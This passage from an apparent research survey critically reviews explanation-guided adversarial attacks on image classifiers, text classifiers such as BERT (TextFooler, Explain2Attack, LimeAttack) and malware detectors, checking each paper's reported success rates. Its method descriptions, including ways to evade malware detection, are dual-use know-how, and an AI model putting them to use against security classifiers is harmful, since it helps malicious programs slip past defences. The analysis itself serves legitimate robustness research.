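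A copy's accuracy doesn't show how useful it is for making adversarial examples, because two classifiers can agree on nearly every photograph and still have different gradients. An attack built on one may therefore fail on the other. Training a copy to match the target's gradients should help, but Milli et al. and Miura et al. measured how well their copies classified images, not whether adversarial examples built on them fooled the target. The closest evidence comes from EGSMA, which raised the score-based success rate at 1,000 queries from 6.7% to 60.0% with SmoothGrad, but only to 11.7% with Integrated Gradients.

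## Using explanations to choose which pixels to change

An attacker can also use an explanation to rank the pixels by importance, then change only the few at the top. This needs much less from the explanation than gradient estimation does.

The drawback of changing fewer pixels is that each one may have to change more. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Explanation-Guided Minimum Adversarial Attack* that using an explanation let them perturb an area 90% smaller than Carlini and Wagner's attack does on CIFAR-10, with similar success and distortion. If distortion here means L2 distance, each changed pixel has to change about √10, or 3.2, times as much.

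### A ranking gives no direction

For a linear classifier, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give pixel i the same value,

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ),

where wᵢ is the pixel's weight and bᵢ its reference value. With a black reference, the three-pixel image (0.6, 0.3, 0.4), with weights (2, −3, 0.5), again gets (1.2, −0.9, 0.2), which puts the first pixel on top. An attacker who replaces it with black lowers the "cat" score from 0.5 to −0.7 and flips the label. One who replaces it with a bright 0.9 raises the score to 1.1.

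An attacker who has the signs and knows the reference can still work out which way to change each pixel. Pixels with positive values should move towards the reference, and pixels with negative values away from it. In the example, this means darkening the first and third pixels and lightening the second, which is the only combination that worked under the L∞ budget of 0.1. The rule requires both the signs and the reference, and in a deep network it is only a rough guide.

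In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) looked for a direction in the data instead. They plotted pixels' SHAP values against their brightness across hundreds of images. For some pixels the SHAP value rose with brightness and for others it fell, but nearly all the curves came close to zero at about the same brightness, around 0.4 for photographs of animal faces and 0.3 or lower for handwritten digits. Together, the curves look like a butterfly. The linear formula predicts a similar pattern, since φᵢ is zero wherever a pixel equals its reference, whatever the sign of its weight.

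Their attack selects pixels that have a large SHAP value and are also very dark or very bright. In the text, they propose moving pixels that support the class towards the middle of the brightness range and pixels that oppose it towards black or white. They argue that weakening the supporting pixels isn't enough, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information and the pattern remains as a gap. But their printed formula uses only the absolute SHAP value and moves every selected pixel towards the middle, including those that oppose the class. For a linear model, moving the opposing pixels this way would raise the correct label's score.

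The attack still did well in their tests. It fooled the classifier on 73% of animal faces, against 52% for the fast gradient sign method, and on 98% of human faces, against 69%. The gradient method did better on cat and dog photographs, 98% to 89%. Mollard and colleagues set the strength of each attack by eye to make the results look about equally subtle, so the comparisons do not use an equal perturbation budget. They present theirs as a white-box attack that requires the model and enough data to compute SHAP values. The printed formula would work with unsigned values from an operator, but they did not test that.

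A ranking by contribution also ignores how far a pixel can still move. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which deals with attacks on a handful of pixels, scores each pixel by the best change available to it:

Φᵢ = max over allowed v of (−gᵢ · v),

where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i and v is any change that keeps the pixel between 0 and 1. For the three-pixel image the scores are 1.2, 2.1 and 0.2. The second pixel is the best target because it is dark and the attacker can brighten it a long way, though SHAP gives it a negative value and ranks the first pixel above it.

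Even this score is only an estimate, because a single-pixel attack makes very large changes and the gradient may reverse along the way. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the estimate's error by λᵢC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λᵢ limits how quickly the gradient changes at that pixel. If no pixel's Φᵢ exceeds its bound, the gradient can't guarantee that changing any one of them will help. In the earlier example with the extra unit 8 × max(0, x₂ − 0.35), the gradient predicts that turning the second pixel white will lower the score by 2.1, but the score rises by 3.1. An attacker with query access can check each change before keeping it.

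### XSub: replacing pixels with those of another class

XSub (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024) copies pixels from an image of another class, so it doesn't have to choose a direction in which to change each pixel. In its setting, the target model returns a prediction and an explanation, and any wrong label counts as success.

1. The attacker sends the image x and receives its label and explanation.
2. The attacker picks another class at random, takes several images of that class and asks for their explanations too.
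3. Among those images, the attacker finds the one containing the single highest explanation value, after adding up the three colour channels at each pixel. Vu and colleagues call it the golden sample.
4. The attacker replaces the K most important pixels of x with the K most important pixels of the golden sample, matching them by rank.

The formula for the last step is

x′ = x − αδ_x + βδ_G.

Here δ_x is a copy of x with every pixel set to zero except the top K, and δ_G is the same for the golden sample. With α = β = 1 the original pixels disappear and the golden ones take their place. Larger values of α and β amplify the change. (The formula works as a replacement only if the golden pixels first move to the positions of the pixels they replace. As printed, each golden pixel stays at its own position, so the attack would blacken one pixel and add brightness to another.)

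The attack copies a pixel because it mattered in the golden sample, where that image's other pixels surrounded it. The method doesn't test whether the same colour lowers the correct class's score in its new surroundings. The attack in *eXIAA* gives some reason to doubt that it does, since its changes also follow explanations but are meant to leave the predicted class unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels, Vu and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network with 82% accuracy. With K = 1, the success rate was 10.30% at α = 1 and 79.62% at α = 100 and β = 1. It reached 96.01% with K = 90, α = 1 and β = 3, and fell somewhat at K = 120. They note that the changes become visible from about K = 30, so they recommend K = 1. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, changing one pixel fooled the classifier more than 80% of the time.

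### A pixel with a brightness of −58.6

The one-pixel results depend on what happens to the pixel after amplification. Vu and colleagues scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, and they describe neither a step that clips altered pixels back into that range nor a limit on any norm. Take a grey pixel of 0.6 and a golden pixel of 0.8, placed at the same position:

| α | β | Value from the formula | Value if clipped |
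|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | −58.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 20.6 | 1 |

The setting with the best one-pixel result corresponds to the third row. No camera or image file can produce its brightness of −58.6. If all three colour channels change by that much, the L2 distance is about 103, while the distance between an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image is only 55. Vu and colleagues also normalise the images by mean and standard deviation. If they applied the formula after normalising, the pixel's value would be about −10 on the original scale, which is still impossible.

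Their defence test suggests that they did not clip. They ran XSub against Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a network's internal features. With α = 1, Beatrix caught 8.68% of the altered images at β = 10 and 49.26% at β = 100. Clipping would have made the two sets of images almost identical, since either value of β turns all but the darkest colour values fully bright. A jump that large makes sense only if the network received the out-of-range numbers. The table of detection rates stops at α = 10, so it leaves out the setting that produced the 79.62%.

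The altered pictures can still look harmless because display software usually clips out-of-range pixel values, so the changed pixel appears as an ordinary black dot. A service that accepts image files would clip the value in the same way before passing the image to the classifier, which would reduce the attack to a single black pixel. Vu and colleagues give no success rate for that case, and the closest figure they report is the 10.30% for an unamplified replacement.

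Amplification also leaves the golden sample with little role in the attack. With α = 100 and β = 1, it supplies 0.8 of a total change of about 59. At that α, the success rate stayed between 74.57% and 79.62% as β varied from 1 to 100. The best one-pixel result is therefore evidence that a huge negative number at one pixel breaks the classifier, but it provides little evidence about the effect of features borrowed from another class. It is also unclear whether the explanation matters, because Vu and colleagues did not test the same number at a random pixel for comparison.

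The 96.01% result is more believable as an attack on images. Tripling a golden pixel's value pushes it above 1 if it started above 1/3, but only modestly. The attack changes 90 pixels, or about 9% of the picture, and the changes are easy to see.

A smaller problem is that the number of attacked images doesn't match the model's accuracy. Vu and colleagues say they attacked only images that the clean model classified correctly, and they give the number as 9,806. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a model with 82% accuracy should classify about 8,200 correctly. They probably did not inflate the success rate by counting the other 1,606 images as successes, because those alone would make it about 16%, above the reported 10.30%.

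### How cheap and how black-box is XSub?

Vu and colleagues describe the number of queries XSub needs as constant. For each image, the attacker needs one explained prediction and then applies a formula. They leave the search for golden samples out of this count because the attacker can do it in advance. That is fair for someone attacking thousands of images, who can reuse one golden sample per class, but for someone disguising a single image, the search accounts for nearly all the queries, and it grows with the number of candidates examined.

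The count also omits tuning. The experiments drew on five values of α, five of β and six of K, which makes up to 150 combinations, and success varied enormously among them. An attacker facing an unfamiliar model would have to guess a good setting or pay for trials. XSub makes one attempt and has no step that checks whether it worked. (At α = 100 and β = 1 an attacker could skip the golden sample altogether, which would make the attack cheap indeed.)

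The claim of black-box access depends on the explainer. Vu and colleagues write that SHAP "has no access to the target model". This is true of the version of SHAP that works from queries, but not of DeepExplainer, the version used in the experiments. Mollard and colleagues point out that SHAP is a framework that runs other methods in the background. One of these is DeepLIFT, which passes differences in activation back through a network's layers. DeepExplainer builds on DeepLIFT, so whoever runs it needs access to those layers.

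XSub can still count as black-box if the target model's operator runs DeepExplainer and publishes the SHAP values. Vu and colleagues assume a target that returns explanations, so their threat model is coherent even though their stated reason for choosing SHAP is not. An attacker who got only predictions would have to compute SHAP values from queries, and the constant number of queries would no longer look small.

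### EG-Booster: editing another attack's output

*EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) starts from an adversarial image produced by another attack, successful or not. It computes SHAP values for the original image and uses only their signs, which show whether each pixel supported the correct label (positive) or counted against it (negative).

The method then restores the original value of each pixel with a negative SHAP value, because changing such pixels is unlikely to help. If the baseline attack had succeeded, EG-Booster queries the model after each restoration and undoes any that brings back the correct label. If the model still gives the correct label after this pass, EG-Booster adds random changes to pixels with positive SHAP values, one at a time, until the label changes or no such pixels remain. It shrinks any change that exceeds the perturbation budget.

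The change is random because a positive SHAP value does not show whether the pixel should be made lighter or darker. But using only the signs of SHAP values makes the method stable. Repeated runs of SHAP often give different top-ten pixels, but the signs seldom change, and EG-Booster led to almost exactly the same predictions every time.

The rule about negative pixels is harder to defend. Suppose a baseline attack on the three-pixel image has moved the third pixel the wrong way and stopped at (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), where the score is 0.05 and the label is still "cat". Correcting the third pixel would be enough to change the label. But the second pixel has a SHAP value of −0.9, so EG-Booster restores it to 0.3, which raises the score to 0.35. It can then change only the first and third pixels, which can't bring the score below 0.25 within the budget of 0.1. The second pixel already counted against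 "cat", and the attacker could have made it count for more. Mollard and colleagues make the same point when they argue for strengthening the pixels that oppose a class. The rule need not fail on a photograph, which has thousands of positive pixels, but it does discard useful changes.

Amich and Eshete add that undoing some changes leaves more of the budget for new ones. This is true under an L2 budget, which limits the total change across all pixels. An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so restoring one pixel doesn't allow larger changes to the others.

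The table shows some of their results, all at a nominal budget of 0.3. The last column shows the average change in the number of altered features.

| Target | Baseline attack | Success alone | With EG-Booster | Altered features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | Fast gradient sign, L∞ | 28.20% | 89.71% | +14.44% |
| MNIST network | MIM, L∞ | 41.34% | 79.08% | −5.49% |
| CIFAR-10 network | Fast gradient sign, L2 | 22.36% | 30.14% | −48.52% |
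| CIFAR-10 network | Fast gradient sign, L∞ | 83.04% | 87.45% | −49.62% |
| CIFAR-10 network | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 99.22% | 99.22% | −52.16% |
| CIFAR-10 network | HopSkipJump, L∞ | 14.04% | 28.87% | −36.18% |
| Defended CIFAR-10 ResNet | Fast gradient sign, L2 | 9.75% | 18.05% | −41.23% |
| Defended CIFAR-10 ResNet | SPSA, L∞ | 10.80% | 23.46% | −42.11% |

Amich and Eshete classify MIM, HopSkipJump and SPSA as black-box attacks. MIM follows the gradient of a model's loss, so it is a black-box attack only if that gradient comes from a surrogate model. HopSkipJump needs only the target model's predicted labels, and SPSA estimates gradients by querying the model with random perturbations of the input.

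The most convincing result, in the last column, is that EG-Booster removed about half of the changes made by Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 without lowering the success rate by even one percentage point. But it needs many queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if half of them have negative SHAP values, checking the removals one by one takes about 1,500 queries. Amich and Eshete report average running times of 27 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 82 seconds for the ResNet.

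The large gains on MNIST may be due more to weak baselines than to EG-Booster. Any change within an L2 budget of 0.3 is also within an L∞ budget of 0.3, because no single pixel can change by more than the L2 norm of the whole change. An attack limited by L∞ should therefore succeed at least as often as one limited by L2. On MNIST, however, the L2 attacks succeeded on over 99% of digits and the L∞ attacks on only 28% to 55%. Either the L2 attacks exceeded the budget or the L∞ attacks were much weaker than they could have been, and in the second case EG-Booster had a lot of room to improve them. EG-Booster improved strong L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 by one to five percentage points.

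EG-Booster's black-box results have the same problem as XSub's. Amich and Eshete also used DeepExplainer and wrote that it has no access to the target. No operator hands over the explanation values in their setting, because they designed EG-Booster for developers who test their own models before release. The HopSkipJump results in the table come from a hard-label attack that used information from inside the network.

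### The 28.87% that XSub quotes

Vu and colleagues compare XSub with only one other attack, EG-Booster. They write that EG-Booster performs poorly on black-box models, with an evasion rate of just 28.87%, and that XSub beats it once α or β exceeds 5. That rate is the HopSkipJump result on CIFAR-10, where EG-Booster doubled a baseline of 14.04%, but EG-Booster's black-box evasion rates range from 23.46% on the defended network to 79.08% on MNIST.

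More fundamentally, the two success rates aren't comparable because the attacks had different limits on how much they could change pixels, and neither has beaten the other under the same limit. EG-Booster reached 28.87% while changing each pixel by at most 0.3. XSub reached 79.62% with changes roughly 200 times as large, concentrated on one pixel. The two attacks also targeted different networks. When XSub keeps its pixel within the normal range, at α = β = 1, its success rate is 10.30%, which is lower than EG-Booster's, although XSub changes only one pixel.

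The HopSkipJump baseline also looks weak here. It succeeded on 14.04% of images, while one step along the sign of the gradient fooled the same network on 83.04% at the same L∞ budget. HopSkipJump needs many queries to get close to the original image, so its rate is probably low because it was allowed few queries.

### Attacks that compute their explanation from queries

Other attacks work out an explanation from the target's answers, so they need neither access to the network's internals nor explanations supplied by its operator. An early example, *Black Box Explanation Guided Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Jing, Meng and colleagues, 2019), speeds up the Boundary Attack, which is slow because it takes random sideways steps. Wang (2022), in *Decision Based Black Box Attack Specific to Large Size Images*, adds that this sampling is not guaranteed to converge. Jing, Meng and colleagues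 treat the attack as a constrained random search and use a black-box explanation to guide it. In their abstract, they claim a 64% improvement in attack efficiency over the Boundary Attack. That would make the new attack almost three times as fast if it means 64% fewer queries, but would save only about 39% of the queries if it means 64% more progress per query.

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Example Attacks* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model-agnostic explanation method and an attack based on it, MEAttack. According to the abstract, MEAttack's success rate is 4.54% to 47.42% higher than AutoZOOM's, and it is 2.6 to 4.2 times as query-efficient. AutoZOOM, from 2019, estimates gradients from queries and uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, to reduce the number of dimensions it has to search. These results are weak evidence of how MEAttack would compare with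 the stronger query-based attacks that appeared between 2019 and 2024.

Later work has attacked other kinds of model. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) attacks classifiers of tabular data, such as records used in fraud detection, using only the predicted labels. The attack picks a feature with probability proportional to its absolute SHAP value. If the feature is numerical, the attack then draws a random change, so the direction is again random. It widens the search until the label flips, then uses bisection to find the decision boundary. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong.

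Kazoom and colleagues report success rates above 90%, but their search keeps widening until it succeeds, so it will nearly always succeed. The size of the change is more informative. They measure it with a distance that weights each feature by its absolute SHAP value. This distance counts changes to important features as larger, even though the selection rule favours those features. The attack also needs SHAP values for every record, and obtaining them takes extra queries unless the operator supplies them.

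*Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) presents BlackCAtt, an attack on object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find. BlackCAtt hides parts of the image and checks whether the detection remains. It uses the results to rank the pixels and find a minimal sufficient set, meaning a smallest set of pixels that still produces the detection when a neutral value replaces all the others. It then changes only pixels in this set, adding them in order of rank, and afterwards tries to reduce the number of changed pixels and the strength of the changes.

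Navaratnarajah and colleagues found that 62.45% of these sets included pixels outside the object's box. In a first test, they altered the sets in a single step, without refinement. For the detector YOLO, changing the part inside the box removed the detection in 7.8% of cases, and changing the part outside removed it in 3.3%. However, the successful outside changes covered less than a third of the area. For another detector, RT-DETR, the rates were 0.10% and 0.07%.

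Such low rates are less surprising given that the pixels in a sufficient set are enough for the detection but may not be necessary for it. An image may contain several sufficient sets, as Navaratnarajah and colleagues note, so an attacker who changes the pixels in one leaves the others intact. To make the detector miss the object, the attacker has to change pixels that are necessary for the detection, and a ranking by sufficiency finds those only indirectly.

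BlackCAtt did better as a filter for a standard attack. When the target also returns scores, BlackCAtt can confine Square Attack, a score-based random search, to the sufficient set. This cut the share of the image altered from 0.987 to 0.072, with a similar success rate. The success rate is the more interesting result, because any small mask would have reduced the altered area and Square Attack is not designed to keep it small. The comparison also isolates the effect of pixel choice better than XSub's does, because the underlying attack stays the same.

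Two papers from 2025 use similar ideas. Panebianco (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy*, estimates gradients only for the pixels that Grad-CAM highlights on a surrogate model. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) uses LIME to choose which program instructions to alter.

### Sparse attacks that manage without an explanation

Several black-box attacks change only a few pixels without using explanations. *RLGPA* (2026) lists Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack among those that use scores, and Pointwise and SparseEvo among those that need only labels. Sparse-RS swaps a few randomly chosen pixels for new ones, sets each colour channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1 at random, and keeps the result only if the loss improves. The pixel values therefore stay within the valid range, and the attack finds both the position and the direction of each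 change by trial and error.

One of these attacks is very similar to XSub. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Vo and colleagues that replaces pixels with those of a synthetic image and uses Bayesian search to choose which ones to replace. This method learns from the target's outputs which replacements work, whereas XSub relies on the explanation without testing the replacements. Vu and colleagues did not compare XSub with this method or Sparse-RS, so it remains unclear whether an explanation finds the right pixels faster than a search that uses the same number of queries.

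## Text and malware classifiers

Words and program code can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts the way pixel values can, so knowing which direction lowers the classifier's score doesn't help much if no valid word or program lies in that direction. The edit must also preserve the text's meaning or the program's function, whereas changing a few pixels rarely alters what an image shows. The attacker therefore uses an explanation mainly to decide where to edit.

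### Ten words, eleven queries

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, a score-based attack that deletes each word in turn and records how far the original label's score drops. For example, a classifier might give the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful" a score of 0.90 for "positive" before any word is deleted.

| Deleted word | Score without it | Drop |
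|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| but | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| truly | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| acting | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| plot | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| The, is, the, is | 0.90 | 0 |
| thin | 0.96 | −0.06 |

This takes eleven queries, one for the full sentence and ten for the shortened versions. Deleting "wonderful" also flips the label, so TextFooler adds the 0.55 that "negative" gains and gives the word an importance of 1.10. It removes function words such as "the", "is" and "but" only after ranking all the words, so five of the ten deletions were wasted. An attacker who filtered first would need only six queries.

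The attack then finds up to 50 synonyms for "wonderful". It selects those that are the same part of speech and keep the sentence's meaning similar, as measured by a separate language model. It then tries each one on the target. If none flips the label, it keeps the synonym with the lowest score and moves on to "truly". With eight usable synonyms for the first word and six for the second, the attack makes 25 queries in total.

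The table of drops, which the attacker computed from queries, is itself an explanation with one number per feature. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) had already proposed interpreting neural networks by erasing words and other parts of a model's representation. The drop is also one term in a word's Shapley value, the contribution the word makes when it is added last. Because deletion measures only this contribution, it can miss the importance of redundant words. In "a great, wonderful film", the label can survive the removal of either adjective because the other remains, so both can look unimportant.

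TextFooler still needs the word ranking. Jin and colleagues found that the attack was ineffective when it picked words at random. With the ranking, it cut the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model, from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB film reviews by changing 6.1% of the words, using an average of 1,134 queries per review. Ranking takes about one query per word and the reviews average 215 words, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the queries. Testing synonyms accounts for most of the rest. Against a convolutional network, the attack needed 524 queries, and ranking used about two fifths of them.

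### Explain2Attack: learning the ranking elsewhere

Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, try to avoid the queries used to rank words. Their attacker trains two networks on a similar public dataset, for example Yelp business reviews when the target classifies film reviews. One network, the selector, picks k words from each text, and the other predicts the label from those words alone. Through this training, the selector learns to pick the words most informative about the label. The attacker then discards the second network and uses the selector's internal scores to rank the words of any text without querying the target. The search for synonyms works as in TextFooler and still needs the target's scores.

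The after-attack accuracies of the two methods differ by less than 0.6 percentage points in all eight comparisons. Explain2Attack usually needs fewer queries but changes more words.

| Target and dataset | Average length of text | TextFooler: queries | Explain2Attack: queries | TextFooler: words changed | Explain2Attack: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 215 | 980.5 | 873.5 | 18.7 | 22 |
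| Convolutional, IMDB | 215 | 444 | 404.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Recurrent, IMDB | 215 | 500.2 | 440.5 | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| Convolutional, Amazon film reviews | 100 | 378.7 | 349.4 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Recurrent, Amazon film reviews | 100 | 392.7 | 369.3 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| BERT, MR | 20 | 181.6 | 184.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Convolutional, MR | 20 | 112.8 | 108.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Recurrent, MR | 20 | 117.5 | 114.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

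On IMDB, Explain2Attack saved 107 queries against BERT, 60 against the recurrent network and 40 against the convolutional one. Skipping the deletion ranking should have saved about 215, one for each word in a 215-word review. It probably used the rest to try extra synonyms, because the borrowed ranking is less accurate and the attack has to work through more words before the label flips. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, ranking by deletion takes so few queries that Explain2Attack saved only three or four on two targets and used two or three more on BERT.

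Hossam and colleagues also report the number of queries per changed word, and Explain2Attack does better on this measure in every comparison. But an attack can improve this figure by changing more words, which makes the text look more suspicious. They tried several substitute datasets and reported the one that worked best against each target. A real attacker would have to query the target to find out which dataset works best.

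The selector learns which words matter for the task rather than for this particular target. A follow-up, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (2021), trains the selector on the target's outputs instead of the substitute dataset's labels. This raised the attack rate and lowered the average number of queries on most of the datasets, though collecting the outputs also takes queries. The more texts an attacker disguises, the fewer of these extra queries each text requires on average.

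### When the target returns only labels

Without scores, deletion gives little information. In the ten-word sentence, deleting "wonderful" would still change the label, but the other nine words would tie. In a longer review full of praise, no single deletion would change the label. Earlier hard-label attacks on text therefore did not rank words. They replaced words at random until the label was wrong, then tried to bring the text closer to the original, as the Boundary Attack does with images.

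*LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) ranks words by masking several at a time. For a text of n words, the attacker sends n copies with random words masked and fits LIME's linear model to the returned labels. A ten-word sentence gives ten labels for eleven unknowns (ten word weights and a constant), so the fit also depends on LIME's penalty on complicated models.

Ten queries can be enough when one word decides the label. Suppose that word is "wonderful" and each of the ten copies masks half the words at random. The label flips in exactly the copies where "wonderful" is missing, and any other given word has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being missing from exactly the same copies. Ten labels are much less informative when the prediction depends on many words together. Zhu and colleagues found that SHAP and decision trees did no better than LIME with so few queries.

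After the ranking, the attacker has no scores showing which synonym came closest to working. LimeAttack keeps about ten candidate sentences at each step, of which a third are the most similar to the original, a third are the least similar, and a third are random. Zhu and colleagues use this mixture because always taking the least similar sentence did not give the best success rate. On seven datasets, they report a higher success rate than four earlier hard-label attacks under the same small query budget.

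They also tested whether LIME helps when scores are available, and found no significant advantage over deletion. The benefit of a formal explanation method here depends on what the target returns. Later work on this setting includes ViWHard (2025), which uses a trained discriminator to identify important words, and *OASIS* (2026). *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025), which assumes more access to the target, also uses explanations to choose words and replaces them with synonyms, so the basic method has changed little since TextFooler.

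XAI-Attack, by Bayer and colleagues (2024), explains texts that the classifier already gets wrong to find words that it has wrongly learned to associate with a class. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels a scathing review "positive" and the explanation puts most of the weight on the director's name. An attacker who mentions the same director in other negative reviews may be able to get those labelled "positive" too. One explained mistake can therefore help attack many texts, whereas TextFooler has to rank the words of each text separately. However, the attacker needs examples with known correct labels to recognise the mistakes.

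### Borrowed explanations against malware detectors

A malware detector usually classifies a program from a list of numbers that describe it. In *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) worked with EMBER, a public dataset that describes a million Windows programs by 2,381 features each. The target was a set of boosted decision trees that returned only a label. The attacker trained a neural network as a surrogate, explained its decision on a malicious program, and went through the features in order of importance, skipping those that would be hard to change without breaking the program. The attack relies on the same features being important to both models.

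The table shows the share of detected malware that got past the target, followed by the average number of features changed.

| Ranking | Same training data and features | Different training data | Different training data and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 37.66%, 3.47 | 35.06%, 3.79 | 34.42%, 3.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 37.71%, 3.46 | 34.63%, 3.83 | 34.19%, 3.88 |
| Random | 36.36%, 4.10 | 11.54%, 3.63 | 0.11%, 7.91 |

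In the last column, the target and the surrogate each used a random half of the features and shared only 32% of the full list. The explanation-guided attack still succeeded about a third of the time while changing about four features. Two other explanation methods gave almost identical results.

In the first column, however, random ranking did nearly as well as ranking by the explanation. This suggests that the limit of about 37% came from how few features the attacker could safely change, and that the explanation mostly saved the attacker about one edit.

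The collapse of the random ranking in the other columns is harder to explain. A random ranking doesn't use the surrogate's explanation, so a worse surrogate shouldn't make it worse. The target barely changed, with its accuracy falling only from 97.57% to 96.77%. Random choice would waste some edits on features the target no longer uses, but this can't explain the drop to 11.54%, where the target still used every feature. The surrogate may also have guided the choice of new values, but poor values should have hurt the explanation-guided attacks too. If each column used a single random order, luck could explain much of the difference. Rosenberg and colleagues do not report repeated random rankings, so the gap between 34% and 0.11% probably overstates what the explanation contributed.

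They also give no query counts and list query efficiency as future work. The attacker checks the target's label during the attack, which could be expensive or easy to notice if the detector runs in the cloud.

### Which changes caused the evasion?

Amich and Eshete started with inputs that an attack had already changed, explained the target's new prediction, and compared the explanation with the list of changes. If a changed feature still supported the original label, they counted the change as an error. They called an adversarial example highly correlated with its changes if more than half of the changes pushed towards a wrong label.

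The experiments covered eight models. Five classified programs using 1,549 yes-or-no features that recorded what each program did when it ran, two used the EMBER malware dataset, and one recognised handwritten digits. On average, 45% of each model's adversarial examples fell below the threshold for high correlation. The error rate averaged 36% but varied widely between models. It was 4.89% for a neural network on EMBER and 60.73% for a random forest on the yes-or-no features.

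Part of that error rate may come from the measure. An explanation of the altered input shows whether a feature supports the label now, but not whether changing it helped the attack. In the successful attack on the three-pixel image, the pixels went from (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), and all three changes were necessary. With a black reference, SHAP gives the new image the values (1.0, −1.2, 0.15). The first and third pixels still support "cat", though less than before, so the measure would count two of the three necessary changes as errors.

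Yes-or-no features largely avoid this problem. The attack could only switch features on, and LIME compares a feature's presence with its absence, so the sign of a feature's LIME weight gives some indication of the effect of switching it on. But Amich and Eshete acknowledge that LIME's explanations of a random forest may be inaccurate.

Explanations then guided the attack, which changed only features that had supported the correct label before the attack. This lowered the targets' accuracy by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the five models with yes-or-no features, and from 56.06% to 27.16% for the boosted trees on EMBER. EG-Booster applies the same rule to images but has to guess whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. The rule probably worked so well here because a feature that can only be switched on requires no such guess.

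For the random forest, 51.31% of the guided changes still counted as errors, even though the attack now succeeded every time. Either many changes were unnecessary, or the explanations had the wrong signs. The 36% is therefore better read as a measure of disagreement between attacks and explanations than as a count of unnecessary changes.

### A feature vector is not yet a program

Amich and Eshete changed feature vectors and left open whether real programs could match them, while Rosenberg and colleagues set out to produce programs that still run. Both attacked boosted trees trained on EMBER. Amich and Eshete's guided attack reduced the target's accuracy from 97.3% to 27.16%, whereas at most 38% of the detected programs evaded the target in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. The two attacks differ in other ways, but one would expect an attack to be less successful when the modified programs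 must still run.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) explains that the function that turns a program into features generally can't be inverted, and it has no gradient to follow. Many programs may share one feature vector, and some vectors correspond to no program. For example, suppose a vector lists how often each character occurs in a file, along with the file's length. If an attack adds 40 to one count and changes nothing else, no file can match the new vector, because the counts no longer add up to the length.

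A real edit also changes features that the attacker didn't choose. If the planned vector is x + δ, the edited program has the vector x + δ + η, where η collects these side effects. Suppose the planned change lowers a detector's score from 0.5 to −0.05, below the threshold of zero. If the side effects add 0.1 to the score, it becomes 0.05 and the detector still catches the program. In general, the attacker can't calculate η in advance. A successful feature vector is therefore necessary for a successful program, but not sufficient.

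Attacks on network intrusion detectors have the same problem, since the attacker must turn altered features back into real traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that studies that do modify packets have not tested whether the traffic is still malicious. Their success rates may therefore overstate the danger by counting harmless traffic as successful attacks.

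Text attacks can produce readable sentences, but automatic similarity checks let odd ones through. Hossam and colleagues present an example as preserving the meaning in which the attack changes the film title "High Fidelity" to "high faithful", flipping the classifier's label for a favourable review. A reader would still see that the review is favourable, but would also notice the error.

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) points out that one version of SHAP queries the model with combinations of features that no real program would have. Another version, which respects the dependencies between features, can give credit to features that the model never uses. If the model uses one feature and four others are redundant with it, all five get equal credit. An attacker who trusted this ranking might edit one of the four unused features, which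 would not affect the score unless the edit also changed the feature the model uses. The paper also proves that the sign of an unused feature's value can reverse when the data distribution changes, which is a problem for attacks that rely on signs from a surrogate trained on different data.

Explanation-guided attacks also work against newer detectors. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) reports success rates close to 100% on a small dataset and 94% on a larger one, against a language model that reads a map of the possible paths through a program. The attacker had full access to the model, so these rates are weak evidence of what a black-box attacker with a surrogate model could achieve.

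## Borrowing the explanation from another model

If the target returns no explanation, the attacker can explain a surrogate model's decision instead, as Rosenberg and colleagues did to rank the features of malware. For photographs, this assumes that two classifiers that both label a picture "tiger cat" probably both use the pixels that show the cat. If so, the surrogate's attribution map shows roughly where the target is sensitive. The surrogate can be any available model for the same task, whereas EGSMA needs one fine-tuned on the target's explanations.

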